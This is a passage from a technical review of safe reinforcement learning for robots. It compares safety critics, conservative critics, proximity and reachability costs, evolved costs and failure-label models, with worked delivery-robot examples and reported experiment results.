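where Q is a pessimistic estimate of future cost if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy. If Φ is below d the robot takes the action, and otherwise the cautious policy acts. Q includes a penalty for uncertainty about the robot's movement, so it can fall as data accumulate and leave the learner more freedom. The learner trains in a model of the world where the run stops whenever the cautious policy would have had to step in. Stopping there earns only what the cautious policy would still have collected, so the learner looks for safe ways to do better.

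Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the budget in every episode. The proof requires a cautious policy that is safe, a model whose uncertainty estimates cover its errors, and a cost function with a known limit on its slope. The last condition excludes a bumper signal, as it does for ActSafe. The team also tested SOOPER on physical hardware and reports that the guarantees held.

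The guarantee limits discounted cost, so it weakens late in a run. With a budget of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, an action at step 0 needs a Q below 0.01. By step 200, γ^t is 0.13, so any action with a Q below about 0.075 is acceptable if no cost has occurred yet.

Data from real crashes of a cheap machine doesn't contain a simulator's errors. In *Learning to Fly by Crashing* (2017), Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta flew a small drone along simple random paths until it hit something, and repeated this for 11,500 crashes. They labelled images from early in each flight as safe and those from just before the crash as unsafe, so each crash supplied many examples. A network trained on these images steered the drone through cluttered indoor spaces, including some with people walking around.

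Crash data from a drone is only partly useful for another robot. The images show what real walls, furniture and glass look like just before an impact, which is hard to simulate. But the distance at which an image counts as unsafe depends on the drone's speed and how quickly it can stop. If the images labelled unsafe come from the drone's last half metre of flight, a delivery robot that needs two metres to stop gets the warning a metre and a half too late. The delivery robot's camera is also lower, so the underside of a table may look quite different.

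### Overestimating risk on purpose

A learner without recordings, labels or a simulator can still treat unfamiliar actions as risky. Bharadhwaj and colleagues do this with a critic that needs only the binary failure signal. It minimises

α(E_data[Q] − E_policy[Q]) + ½E[(Q − target)²]

The second term is the usual training error, with the target from the recursion described earlier. The first lowers Q for actions in the stored data and raises it for actions the current policy would choose in the same states. If each state and action had its own table entry, one update would give

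Q(s,a) = target + α(π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1)

where π(a|s) is how often the current policy chooses the action and β(a|s) is how often it occurs in the data for that state. With α = 0.5, the value from the experiments, suppose a fast turn makes up 10% of the data for a corner. If the policy now chooses it 12% of the time, Q rises by 0.1.

This helps before the first collision, when an ordinary critic gives every action a value of 0. The conservative critic gives a positive value to any action the policy has started to favour, whether or not it is dangerous. However, the estimate is too high only on average over the policy's choices. If the policy had cut the probability of the fast turn to 5%, Q would drop by 0.25, although the turn would be just as dangerous.

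The robot uses the critic as a filter. It samples an action from its policy and takes it only if Q is at most

(1 − γ)(d − V̂)

where V̂ is the average number of failures per episode in the previous batch. With γ = 0.99, a budget of 0.03 and no recent failures, the threshold is 0.0003. With more than three failures per hundred episodes it is negative, and no action can pass. After 100 rejected samples the robot takes the one with the lowest Q. A network's outputs are rarely accurate to 0.0003, so in practice the robot probably takes the safest-looking sample much of the time.

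### The failure bound

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that the total number of failures over T steps is at most of order

√(|S||A|T)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. They call this sublinear growth: training four times as long at most doubles the bound, so the failure rate per step falls. The total can still grow without limit, unlike the exposure bound for the table of Castellano and colleagues.

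The bound holds with high probability under these conditions:

- The budget shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t counts policy updates.
- The robot runs one episode after each update.
- Each update changes the policy by at most a fixed amount.
- The critic overestimates risk enough to cover the error from that change.

The last condition is hard to meet. With the settings from the experiments, the worst-case version requires the critic to overestimate the cost advantage by more than 28 on average. Since Bharadhwaj and colleagues cap Q at 1, the overestimate cannot exceed 2. The requirement falls to about 0.14, leaving aside sampling error, if an update changes no state's expected risk by more than 0.01.

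The bound is also large. With the 28,224 state-action pairs in Castellano and colleagues' table and a hidden constant of 1, it would allow 168,000 failures in a million steps, or about one every six steps.

The experiments are more encouraging. Bharadhwaj and colleagues ran simulations of two navigation tasks, two robot-arm pushing tasks, and one walking task with a four-legged robot, using four random seeds for each. Their method reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better reward. In the walking task, all the methods started with a controller that could already stand.

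Even with a budget of 0, the robots failed quite often at first because the critic was still inaccurate. The average number of failures dropped below the specified limit after about 500 episodes. That is fine in a simulator, but the delivery robot could do a lot of damage in 500 episodes.

### The price of caution

In experiments by Bharadhwaj and colleagues, robots earned reward more slowly under stricter budgets. A critic that greatly overestimates risk can prevent the robot from learning, because no action passes the filter. The limit of 100 samples avoids this, but Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that it also breaks the safety guarantee early in training, when the critic's errors are largest.

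Too much caution also distorts the slope of the critic's estimates, as in the comparison by Bethell and colleagues described earlier. Their uncertain safety critic had the most accurate slope in that comparison. Across all their experiments, it reduced violations by about 40% with similar or higher reward, although average cost in the car-like robot's task fell much less.

Ju and colleagues instead use a pessimistic estimate of the probability that the robot stays safe over a fixed number of future steps, and adjust the strength of their filter based on the critic's uncertainty. *SHAPO* (2026) changes the policy update to allow for errors in the policy's own parameters. In simulation, this reduced total failures during training, and it helped more when applied to the policy than to the critic.

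*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to recover the reward that cautious learners miss. It adds a separate exploration policy that favours actions with a high optimistic estimate of reward, and it checks an optimistic (low) estimate of cost against the budget. With a binary cost and no recorded collisions, that cost estimate could be about 0 everywhere, so it would not steer the exploration policy away from a glass cabinet until the robot had hit it.

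## Costs based on distance and near misses

A robot with only a bumper gets no signal to avoid a shelf it has never hit. A dense cost provides that signal because it is already positive while the robot is approaching. But the designer needs a distance sensor, or some other estimate of the robot's state, and has to know which kinds of closeness are dangerous.

### How a cost before contact steers the learner

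Suppose the delivery robot rounds the same corner in two runs and touches nothing in either. It passes the shelf at 0.2 metres in the first run and at 0.6 metres in the second. With the binary cost, every C_t in the policy-gradient formula is 0 in both runs, so the cost doesn't distinguish them. If the cost is instead positive within 0.4 metres of an obstacle, only the first run has any cost, and the update makes that run's actions less likely. The safety critic also gets its first nonzero target from a close pass instead of an impact. The multiplier rule and CPO work as before with the new cost.

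Near misses also give the learner more data. If the robot comes within 0.4 metres of something in 20% of its runs and collides in 1%, then 74% of 30-run batches contain no collision, but only about 0.1% contain no near miss. Over 100 runs, the relative standard error is 20% for the near-miss rate and about 100% for the collision rate. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) uses a proximity cost because collisions are rare in short simulations, while close passes are frequent enough to show whether behaviour has changed. To estimate the collision rate from the near-miss rate, the designer has to know how many near misses occur per collision, and that ratio can change during training.

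The distance measurement has to cover the hazards that matter. A floor-level laser scanner misses tabletops, so the cost can stay at 0 until the robot's load hits the table. In a simulator, the designer can compute the cost from exact distances on the simulator's map, even when training a policy that has no range sensor.

Choosing the margin is harder. A margin of 40 centimetres may be reasonable beside a shelf, but a robot 50 centimetres wide can't drive through a 90-centimetre doorway without coming within 20 centimetres of a doorpost.

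### Four costs for the same approach

Suppose the robot drives towards a shelf, slows down and backs away. Its range sensor reads 1.0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 metres at half-second intervals. It never touches the shelf, so the binary cost is 0 throughout. With d for the current distance, four common dense costs are:

- **Margin indicator:** 1 if d < 0.4, otherwise 0.
- **Hinge:** max(0, 1 − d/0.4), which rises from 0 at the edge of the margin to 1 at contact.
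- **Decrease in distance:** max(0, d_before − d), where d_before is the previous reading.
- **Time-to-collision limit:** 1 if the robot would reach the shelf in less than 0.8 seconds at its current closing speed, otherwise 0.

| Cost | 1.0 m | 0.6 m | 0.3 m | 0.2 m | 0.5 m | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Margin indicator | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Hinge | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
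| Decrease in distance | – | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Time-to-collision limit | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The time-to-collision limit flags the readings at 0.6 and 0.3 metres but not the closest one. The robot covers 0.4 metres in the half second before the 0.6-metre reading, so it is closing at 0.8 metres per second and would cover the remaining distance in 0.75 seconds. At 0.3 metres it is closing at 0.6 metres per second and has 0.5 seconds left. By the closest reading it has slowed to 0.2 metres per second and has one second left.

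The margin indicator gives the same cost at 39 centimetres as at 1 centimetre, so it doesn't help the learner once the robot is inside the margin. The hinge does help there, but it is also 0 everywhere beyond 40 centimetres. The decrease in distance adds cost to every step towards the shelf, even from five metres away.

Three of the totals depend on how often the sensor takes a reading. If the distance changes evenly between readings, the robot spends one second within the margin. At 25 readings per second, the margin indicator would total about 25 instead of 2, the hinge about 7 instead of 0.75, and the time-to-collision limit about 9 instead of 2. The decrease in distance would still total 0.8. A budget chosen for any of the first three at one sampling rate is therefore wrong at another. None of the totals is a probability, so the designer can't reuse the limit of 0.01 collisions per run.

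The time-to-collision limit also has to suit the brakes. A robot that drives at 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in one second at its current speed. A limit of 0.8 seconds would flag the danger too late. With these brakes, a 0.8-second limit is early enough only at speeds up to 1.6 metres per second.

Distance alone can be a poor measure of risk, as Tomashevskiy's experiments with a runtime shield show. The shield checks each action of a trained driving policy and blocks it if its proximity cost exceeds the remaining budget divided by the remaining steps. The threshold is stricter in dense or changing traffic. Over four simulated driving tasks, the shield reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%, even though the shielded cars drove closer to others. The minimum distance fell in every task for which Tomashevskiy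 reports it, for example from 25.4 to 19.8 in the merging task. Since the shield only filters the actions of a finished policy, the experiment does not show the effect of using the same cost in training.

### A safety index with closing speed

Ma and colleagues combine distance and closing speed in one number, the safety index:

φ = σ + d_minⁿ − dⁿ − kḋ

Here d_min is the smallest acceptable distance and ḋ is the rate at which the distance changes, which is negative while the robot approaches. The positive constants σ, n and k set the extra margin, the shape of the distance term and the weight on speed. A high index means danger. The speed term is necessary because a motor's force changes the robot's speed first and its position only later. If the index used distance alone, braking would barely affect it in the same step.

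The policy has to satisfy a rule at every step:

φ(s′) < max(φ(s) − η, 0)

If the index is well above 0, it must fall by more than η in the step. Otherwise, it must be below 0 after the step. With n = 1, d_min = 0.1, σ = 0.05, k = 1 and η = 0.05, and the robot assumed to be already closing at 0.8 metres per second at the first reading, φ is −0.05, 0.35, 0.45, 0.15 and −0.95 for the five readings. The steps that end at 0.6 and 0.3 metres break the rule. The step to the closest reading is allowed because the robot has slowed down enough.

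The designer writes the index by hand. What the learner has to find out is how each action changes it. A network predicts

φ(s′) − max(φ(s) − η, 0)

from the state and action, and a positive prediction means that the action would break the rule. This is the same as a cost critic with a discount factor of 0. Each recorded step gives a complete target, so the network doesn't have to wait for a collision or for the recursion to carry its value backwards. Because the rule applies in every state, Ma and colleagues also replace the single multiplier λ with a network that outputs a separate multiplier for each state.

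They prove that a policy satisfying the rule never becomes unsafe if it starts in a safe state, the environment is deterministic and every state has some action that satisfies the rule. The last condition depends on k. With n = 1, φ changes at a rate of v − kb when a robot driving at speed v brakes at b, so braking lowers φ only if k is greater than v/b. For the delivery robot at 2 metres per second, k has to be above 2. The rule then keeps the robot more than 4 metres from a shelf at that speed, although it can stop within 2 metres. The designer has to know enough about the robot's brakes to choose k, even though the learner needs no model of the robot.

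Besides the Safety Gym tests, Ma and colleagues ran the method on a real vehicle controller connected to a simulation, where they report no violations after convergence.

### Costs that look ahead

Reachability analysis determines whether the robot can still avoid a failure. It uses a function h(x) that is negative in safe states and positive in unsafe ones. The value V(x) is the highest h that the robot will reach from state x if it acts as well as possible. If V(x) is positive, failure is unavoidable, so every action in that state is unviable.

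For a robot heading straight at a shelf, h can be minus the distance, and the best action is to brake. The value is then the stopping distance minus the actual distance:

V = v²/(2b) − d

In the approach above, the robot's stopping distance is 0.32 metres at the second reading, 0.18 at the third and 0.02 at the fourth. It has more room than that each time, so V stays negative. A cost based on V is 0 for the whole approach, although the other four dense costs are positive.

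If the robot takes a corner at 2 metres per second and a shelf stands 1.9 metres beyond it, however, V is already 0.1 at the corner, up to 50 control steps before the bumper closes. A 0.4-metre margin indicator gives a cost only once the robot is 0.4 metres from the shelf. By then the robot is braking hard and has slowed to 1 metre per second, but it still needs 0.5 metres to stop.

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, turn the value into a cost for a car that has to swerve around an obstacle on a slippery road:

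c = V/ε, limited to between 0 and 1

The constant ε sets how quickly the cost rises. With ε = 0.2, the robot at the corner would have a cost of 0.5. Since c is 0 wherever V is negative, the driving policy can use all the space from which the car can still recover.

Their h combines the overlap between the rectangles occupied by the car and the obstacle with a stability condition for the car's sideways and turning motion. It uses a smooth version of the maximum, so the larger value dominates. A swerve that misses the obstacle but makes the car spin therefore also counts as unsafe.

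An exact calculation of V is too expensive for a realistic car, so the team learns it from recorded driving. The training target for a recorded step is

(1 − γ)h(x) + γ max(h(x), V(x′))

where x′ is the next state. The earlier safety critic adds up future cost, but this recursion takes a maximum, so it estimates the worst moment still to come. V also has to assume the best possible action, although the recordings contain only what the drivers did. The method approximates this by giving more weight to the safer recorded actions.

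Five professional test drivers made more than 300 avoidance runs, which became about 4.4 million recorded steps after the team added mirrored and shifted copies. About 35% of the trajectories were collisions. Like the recordings discussed earlier, these trajectories supply the failures before the driving policy learns in simulation.

In simulation, Jiang and colleagues compared the reachability cost with a cost based on h alone, which reflects only the current moment. They used ten random seeds for each policy. Neither version had any collisions. The car completed the manoeuvre in every run with the reachability cost and in 70% of runs with the instantaneous cost. In the other 30%, it missed the target, for example by leaving the road or turning too far. If each seed counts as one result, that is ten successes against seven, a difference that could be due to chance. A third version, which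 combined the reachability cost with the ordinary multiplier rule instead of the three-term controller, succeeded in 90% of runs.

None of these versions used a plain collision flag as its cost, so the comparison doesn't show how much reachability improves on a binary signal. The team also drove a real car at about 15 metres per second with its stability control off. The learned policy and a conventional planner and controller both avoided the obstacle, but the learned policy's peak turning rate was about half as high, at 15.5 degrees per second compared with 32.1.

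### Tilt, height and balance

For a legged robot, the equivalent of distance to a shelf is how far the body is from falling. If the robot counts as fallen at a tilt of 60 degrees, a hinge cost could rise from 0 at 20 degrees to 1 at 60. The equivalent of time to collision is the remaining tilt divided by the tilting speed. A robot at 30 degrees that is tipping over at 60 degrees per second has half a second before it counts as fallen.

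If a robot's legs give way while its body stays level, a cost based on tilt won't detect the collapse, but a cost based on body height can. For example, the cost could start when a body normally carried at 30 centimetres drops below 20. The designer then has to decide how to handle tasks in which the robot should crouch.

The balance margin gives an earlier warning. In its simplest form, it is the horizontal distance from the robot's centre of mass to the edge of the area between its supporting feet. To include speed, the designer can shift the centre of mass by

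v√(z/g)

where v is its horizontal speed, z its height and g the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of 30 centimetres the square root is about 0.17 seconds, so a push that gives the body a speed of 0.5 metres per second shifts the point by almost 9 centimetres. If the edge is 8 centimetres away, the robot still looks balanced by the simple measure, but it has to take a step to avoid falling.

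Measuring body height and balance requires joint angles, foot contacts and an estimate of the body's speed, in addition to a tilt sensor. The balance margin also has to suit the gait. A trotting robot often stands on only two diagonal feet, so its support area is little more than a line and the simple margin is close to 0 even when it is moving normally. Jiang and colleagues' stability condition for a car is similar in that it describes the machine's own motion without reference to obstacles.

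### AutoCost: hand-written and evolved costs

*AutoCost* tests several hand-written costs in Safety Gym and then searches for a better one automatically. It starts from the observation that CPO and PPO-Lagrangian still commit violations after convergence when their cost budget is 0. With a budget of 0.5, their average cost settles at about 0.5, so the budget does affect their behavior.

The first remedy was a negative budget, which no policy can meet because the true cost is never below 0. CPO then treats every policy as over budget and updates it only to reduce cost. The same setting made no difference to PPO-Lagrangian. Its multiplier λ should keep rising after every batch, but a large λ has little effect when a batch without violations gives a cost gradient of 0.

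| Cost and budget | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| True cost, budget 0 | Violations remain | Violations remain |
| True cost, budget −0.1 | Near zero violations, large loss of reward | Much as with budget 0 |
| True cost, budget −1.0 | Zero violations, large loss of reward | Much as with budget 0 |
| Decrease in distance | Zero violations, large loss of reward | Near zero violations, satisfactory reward |
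| Change in distance, positive or negative | Violations remain | Violations remain |
| 1 for any step that does not increase the distance | Zero violations, very low reward | Near zero violations, very low reward |
| True cost plus evolved cost, budget 0 | Zero violations, some loss of reward | Zero violations, some loss of reward |

As in the worked example, the cost is the decrease in distance to the nearest hazard. A budget of 0 forbids every step towards that hazard, however far away it is, so a robot whose goal lies beyond a hazard can hardly move without exceeding the budget. CPO enforces the budget strictly and loses most of the reward, while PPO-Lagrangian weighs cost against reward and finds a better compromise.

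The version that also counts increases in distance, as negative cost, fails because steps away from a hazard cancel steps towards it. The total is the starting distance minus the final distance, which in the worked example is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. A robot that starts half a metre from a hazard, drives through it and finishes a metre away has a total of −0.5, which is within a budget of 0. Potential-based shaping relies on this cancellation.

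The search replaces the hand-written formula with a very small neural network, whose output the learner adds to the true cost. The network takes eight lidar readings of the distance to hazards, passes them through four hidden units and outputs one cost that can't be negative. It has 41 parameters in total, and an evolutionary algorithm sets them in these steps:

1. Draw 50 candidate networks at random.
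2. For each candidate, train one robot with CPO and another with PPO-Lagrangian, using the true cost plus the candidate's output.
3. Rank the candidates by the true cost of the two finished policies, averaged over both.
4. Keep the best five. If more than five candidates reached zero violations, keep those with the most reward.
5. Add random noise to the parameters of the survivors, or rescale them, to create the next 50 candidates.

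No candidate reached zero violations in the first stage. More and more did so in later stages, and the final choice was the zero-violation candidate with the highest reward.

Each stage takes 100 training runs, and the whole search took 54.1 hours. A run in this environment took 3.8 hours, and the computer could handle half of the candidates at a time. The search therefore had time for about seven stages if the two runs for each candidate ran in parallel, or between three and four if they ran one after the other. That amounts to roughly 350 to 700 training runs, many of which must have ended with policies that still committed violations. This is practical in a simulator, but not on a physical robot. *AutoCost* describes the evolved cost as free of expert knowledge, but the method still relies on a simulator, the true cost to rank the candidates, and a designer to select the sensor readings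 that matter.

The search used only one environment, in which a point-shaped robot drives to a goal among hazard zones. With the evolved cost, both algorithms converged to zero violations in that environment, in versions with fixed pillars instead of zones, and in tasks where the robot pushes a box. Each was run with five random seeds, and the algorithms earned less reward than without the extra cost. The pillars are a better test of learning from a binary signal like a bumper's, because their true cost is 1 on contact. The appendix defines the hazard-zone cost as how deep the robot is in the zone, so that cost is already graded.

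The evolved cost also transferred to a wheeled car. With a four-legged robot, only PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations and still learned the task, because CPO earned almost no reward with or without the evolved cost. Using the cost in another simulator or on a physical robot would probably require a new search, since the network depends on Safety Gym's lidar format.

A map of the evolved cost shows high values just outside a hazard and low values farther away, so the search found something close to a safety margin. A hand-tuned margin of three times the normal size also gave zero violations with both algorithms, but at a considerably lower reward. Part of the evolved cost's advantage in reward is due to the selection rule, which favours candidates with high reward.

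*AutoCost* also compares the true cost alone, the evolved cost alone and their sum. The evolved cost alone led to far fewer violations than the true cost alone, but only the sum eliminated them. The search had optimised the network for use in the sum, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the evolved cost alone. With the sum, the learners never reduced the combined cost to its budget of 0. The robots had stopped entering the hazards but still incurred a cost for being near them, so the cost signal continued after the violations ended.

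### A potential field against a collision penalty

A dense cost can also change which policy is best. Hao (2026) studies this in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, using a simulated robot arm that has to move its tip past two pillars to a goal. The policy observes the goal and the tip's position and speed, but not the pillars. The pillars' centres stay in nearly the same place, so the policy can learn where they are from experience.

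Every arm receives a penalty of 0.2 for each step with its tip inside a pillar and a small penalty for every step it takes. Half of the main comparison adds an artificial potential field, a penalty of

1.5 × ((0.08 − d)/0.08)²

when the tip is within 8 centimetres of a pillar's surface. This is a squared hinge. Hao subtracts it from the reward instead of giving it a cost budget, and does not test constrained algorithms.

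The collision penalty is the same whether the arm passes 1 millimetre or 5 centimetres from the pillar. Since a shorter path takes fewer steps, the best policy passes as close to the surface as possible. At the closest point, arms trained without the field had an average clearance of 9.6 millimetres, compared with 47.9 millimetres for arms trained with it. A policy trained with a binary cost and a budget of 0 should also pass close to the pillar, because just missing it satisfies the constraint.

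Hao trained all arms with pillars 30 millimetres in radius and tested them with thicker pillars. The table shows the share of episodes with a collision, averaged over 30 random seeds for the arms that can't observe the pillars and 20 for those that can.

| Pillar radius | Penalty only, pillars hidden | With field, pillars hidden | Penalty only, pillars observed | With field, pillars observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
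| 30 mm (as in training) | 6.5% | 0% | 13.5% | 0% |
| 40 mm | 66.7% | 0% | 58.2% | 0% |
| 55 mm | 90.4% | 5.3% | 83.1% | 1.2% |

The arms with hidden pillars follow the same path whatever the pillar radius, so each extra millimetre of radius reduces their clearance by a millimetre. The field gives them more clearance but doesn't help them adapt to thicker pillars.

The field also removed collisions earlier in training. Hao tested the arms every 15,000 steps, and more than half of those trained with the field had no collisions from the first test onward. Without the field, the median arm took 127,500 steps to stop colliding, and nine of the 30 arms were still colliding when training ended at 150,000 steps.

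However, the paths were 19% longer, and the arms with the field reached only 84% of the most distant goals, compared with 99% for the others. At the original radius, both groups reached the goal without a collision in nearly the same share of episodes (94.3% and 92.5%).

At full speed the tip can cross a pillar in one or two steps, so with a penalty of only 0.2, crossing may lose less reward than going around. Hao therefore also tried penalties of 5 and 10. The penalty of 10 reduced collisions at the original radius from 6.5% to 1.0%, but increased the average clearance only to 17.3 millimetres. With the thickest pillars, only two of the ten arms with this penalty reached at least half of the goals safely, compared with all 30 arms with the field.

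The arms can pass through the pillars, and a collision doesn't end the episode. In early trials where a collision did end it, arms without the field collided in every episode. They would have lost more reward with every further step, so they probably learned to crash early, as the delivery robot might if it lost a little reward every second.

### Collision and near-miss costs together

A designer can also keep the binary cost and add a dense one, each with its own budget. *BAP-SRL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated car at an intersection. A cyclist runs a red light in front of the car, one vehicle follows a metre behind it, and another drives alongside. Each of these three road users has a collision cost and a near-miss cost, which makes six constraints.

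The collision cost is 50 on impact. The near-miss cost is 5 times the product of an estimated collision probability and the harm a collision would do. The probability is

P = (1 − TTC/1.5)²

where TTC is the time to collision in seconds, and P is 0 if TTC is above 1.5. The harm is the sudden change in speed that the car would suffer on impact, which depends on both speeds and masses. For the delivery robot's approach to a heavy shelf, P is 0.25, 0.44 and 0.11 at the second, third and fourth readings. Multiplied by its speed, that gives 0.20, 0.27 and 0.02, so the cost peaks at 0.3 metres and is almost gone at the closest point.

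The six constraints can conflict. For example, braking for the cyclist makes a collision with the vehicle behind more likely. BAP-SRL gives each constraint a weight between 0 and 1 at every recorded step. The weight is higher if the constraint has a large multiplier, if the action raised its predicted cost, or if it concerns the cyclist, whom Lian and colleagues give the highest priority. The policy update multiplies each cost's influence by this weight.

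In about 100 test episodes per method, BAP-SRL collided in 9% and PPO-Lagrangian in 23%. CPO collided in 34%, no better than TRPO, a similar method without constraints, which collided in 31%. The average near-miss cost differed much less between methods. It was 0.48 for BAP-SRL, 0.53 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.57 for CPO. BAP-SRL's near-miss cost was therefore only 9% lower than PPO-Lagrangian's, although it collided 61% less often. Another way of combining the constraints had a near-miss cost of 0.63 and collided in 46% of episodes.

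Lian and colleagues didn't train any of the algorithms with only the collision costs or only the near-miss costs, so their experiment can't show what the near-miss costs contributed. Adding them was not enough to prevent collisions, since constrained methods still collided in 9% to 46% of episodes. Removing the priority for the cyclist doubled BAP-SRL's collision rate to 18%, so the weighting of the costs mattered a lot.

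Even the best policy, BAP-SRL, far exceeded its collision limits. Each collision cost was limited to 0.1 per episode. With a cost of 50 per impact, that permits a collision with each road user in 0.2% of episodes. BAP-SRL hit the cyclist in 2% of episodes, the vehicle behind in 3% and the one alongside in 4%.

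## Dense costs learned from failure labels

A delivery robot with only a bumper can't compute a distance cost, but after a collision it has a record of what it did beforehand. A safety critic uses this record by recursively passing the collision's value back to earlier steps. Several methods instead fit a separate model to the failure labels to learn which earlier steps tend to lead to a failure, and use its output as a proxy cost. Unlike AutoCost, these methods don't have to train a robot to evaluate each candidate cost.

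### The last k steps before a failure

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, train a classifier to predict whether a state lies within k steps of a catastrophe. When a run ends in catastrophe, their method stores the last k states in a danger buffer and the earlier ones in a safe buffer. They train the classifier on equal numbers of states from each buffer, with danger states labelled 1 and safe states labelled 0.

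The learner is a deep Q-network (DQN), which predicts the total reward that follows each action. The classifier changes its training target to

r + max Q(s′,a′) − wF(s′)

where F(s′) is the classifier's output for the next state and w is a penalty weight. The weight rises from 0 to a fixed value during training and, unlike a Lagrange multiplier, doesn't respond to a cost budget.

The method was a response to DQNs forgetting dangers they had learned to avoid. In a toy game, a player earns more reward the higher it stands on a hill, but falls off if it goes too far. A DQN quickly learns to turn back in time, but with more training it forgets the danger and walks uphill from everywhere. Lipton and colleagues tried sampling the stored falls more often, but this didn't help. With the fear model, every learner stopped falling within 14 runs. The benefit seems to come from marking the states before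 a fall as dangerous, which replaying the fall itself doesn't do.

The fear model raised the reward in all three Atari games, but in Seaquest the player lost lives about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the learner may have accepted more catastrophes in exchange for reward, which a fixed penalty permits.

### Choosing k

A k of 5 was enough on the hill, where the player needs only a few steps to turn back, but it was too small for balancing a pole on a cart. Some learners survived for millions of steps, while others kept failing. For those that kept failing, the classifier flagged exactly the last five moves, when it was too late to keep the pole from falling. Lipton and colleagues therefore used k = 20 for this task.

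The delivery robot acts 25 times a second, so k = 5 would cover only the last fifth of a second before a collision. If the robot takes a corner too fast, the impact can come up to 50 steps later, so k has to be at least 50. But if a collision results from a sudden swerve, k = 50 also marks almost two seconds of safe driving as dangerous.

Too large a k can also lower reward. Lipton and colleagues prove that an accurate fear model lowers the average reward per step by at most wε, where ε is the share of steps that the best policy spends in the danger zone. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a weight w of 40, as in the hill game, the bound is informative only if ε is below 2.5%. The best policy for a robot in narrow aisles could easily exceed that share. The extra cost that Gao and colleagues add near stored unsafe states doesn't depend on k.

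### TraCeS: one factor for each step

*TraCeS* needs only a label that says whether a full or partial run has stayed acceptable. It assumes that once a run becomes unacceptable, it stays unacceptable. A recurrent network processes the run one step at a time, keeps a short summary of what has happened, and outputs a factor between 0 and 1 for each step. The product of the factors so far is the predicted probability that the run is still acceptable.

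Suppose the delivery robot drives down an aisle, takes a corner at full speed and brakes hard, and the network outputs factors of 0.99, 0.6 and 0.9 for these three steps. The cost of each step is the negative logarithm of its factor.

| Step | Factor | Probability of no violation so far | Cost | Share of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving down the aisle | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.6% |
| Fast corner | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.511 | 81.6% |
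| Hard braking | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.105 | 16.8% |

The corner gets most of the blame. Hard braking gets much less, even though the robot's probability of having avoided a violation is lowest at that point, because each step's factor measures only how much that step lowers the probability.

The three factors differ because the model is trained on many runs. If this run ended in a collision, its training loss is −ln(1 − 0.53), and lowering the logarithm of any of the factors by the same small amount reduces that loss equally, so its label alone can't produce the differences. The robot also drives down the aisle in many acceptable runs, and training on those runs raises the aisle's factor back towards 1. If fast corners are rare in acceptable runs, their factor stays low.

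Labels partway through a run narrow down when a violation happened. If the run was acceptable up to step 20 but not up to step 40, the violation must have happened between steps 21 and 40.

### From factors to a cost budget

The designer chooses the share κ of runs that should be acceptable. A CMDP needs costs that add up, while the factors multiply, so TraCeS takes logarithms and requires

average total of −ln(factor) ≤ −ln κ

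PPO-Lagrangian can then handle the constraint like any other. For κ = 0.99, the budget is 0.01005, almost exactly the delivery robot's 0.01. Because each factor depends on the run so far, the policy and the cost critic also take the network's summary as input.

By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm is never higher than the logarithm of the average, so if the predictions are accurate, a policy that meets this budget also meets the intended share. The new condition can be much stricter than the original. With κ = 0.9, the budget is 0.105. If all the remaining runs have zero cost, runs like the one in the table can make up 17% of the total, compared with 21% under the original condition. TraCeS caps the cost of a step at 7, so runs with one step at that cap can make up only 1.5% of the total, although κ = 0.9 was meant to allow 10%.

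### Results and label counts

TraCeS was tested on 12 simulated tasks with eight random seeds each. The simulator labeled a run unacceptable once its total true cost exceeded 25. A violation in these experiments is therefore an accumulation of unsafe steps rather than a single event such as a collision.

TraCeS kept the average cost below 25 in all 12 tasks. A simpler method that also had to learn both the cost and its limit did so in five, and PPO-Lagrangian, which received the true cost and the limit, did so in seven. This doesn't necessarily mean that the learned cost is more informative than the true one, because PPO-Lagrangian tends to oscillate around its limit, while the stricter condition in TraCeS favours caution. TraCeS earned less reward than PPO-Lagrangian in 11 of the 12 tasks.

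TraCeS used between 2,627 and 8,832 labelled runs per task, with a label every 20 steps in eight tasks and every five steps in the other four. For the half-cheetah, 2,749 runs of 1,000 steps amount to about 137,000 labels. These figures exclude the labelled runs from an existing dataset used to pretrain the network. Without pretraining, TraCeS still met the limit in all four tasks tested, but earned less reward.

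TraCeS can work with fewer labels by requesting them for runs where its estimate of the total cost is least certain relative to the size of that estimate. With 1,000 labelled runs per task, the average cost stayed below 25 on every task. Results were less reliable with a single label at the end of each run, which is closest to what a bumper provides. The table shows the average true cost for the four tasks in that test.

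| Task | Main experiment | 1,000 runs with labels along the way | 5,000 runs with one label at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 19.5 | 16.3 | 16.6 |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 22.4 | 21.3 | 50.8 |
| Ant, run between boundaries | 21.4 | 23.0 | 26.6 |
| Car, run between boundaries | 23.3 | 21.4 | 6.2 |

The learned costs peaked near the step where the total true cost passed the limit of 25. This shows that the network can find when a run became unacceptable. It is weaker evidence that the network finds the cause, because the unsafe step that crosses the limit is no worse than earlier unsafe steps.

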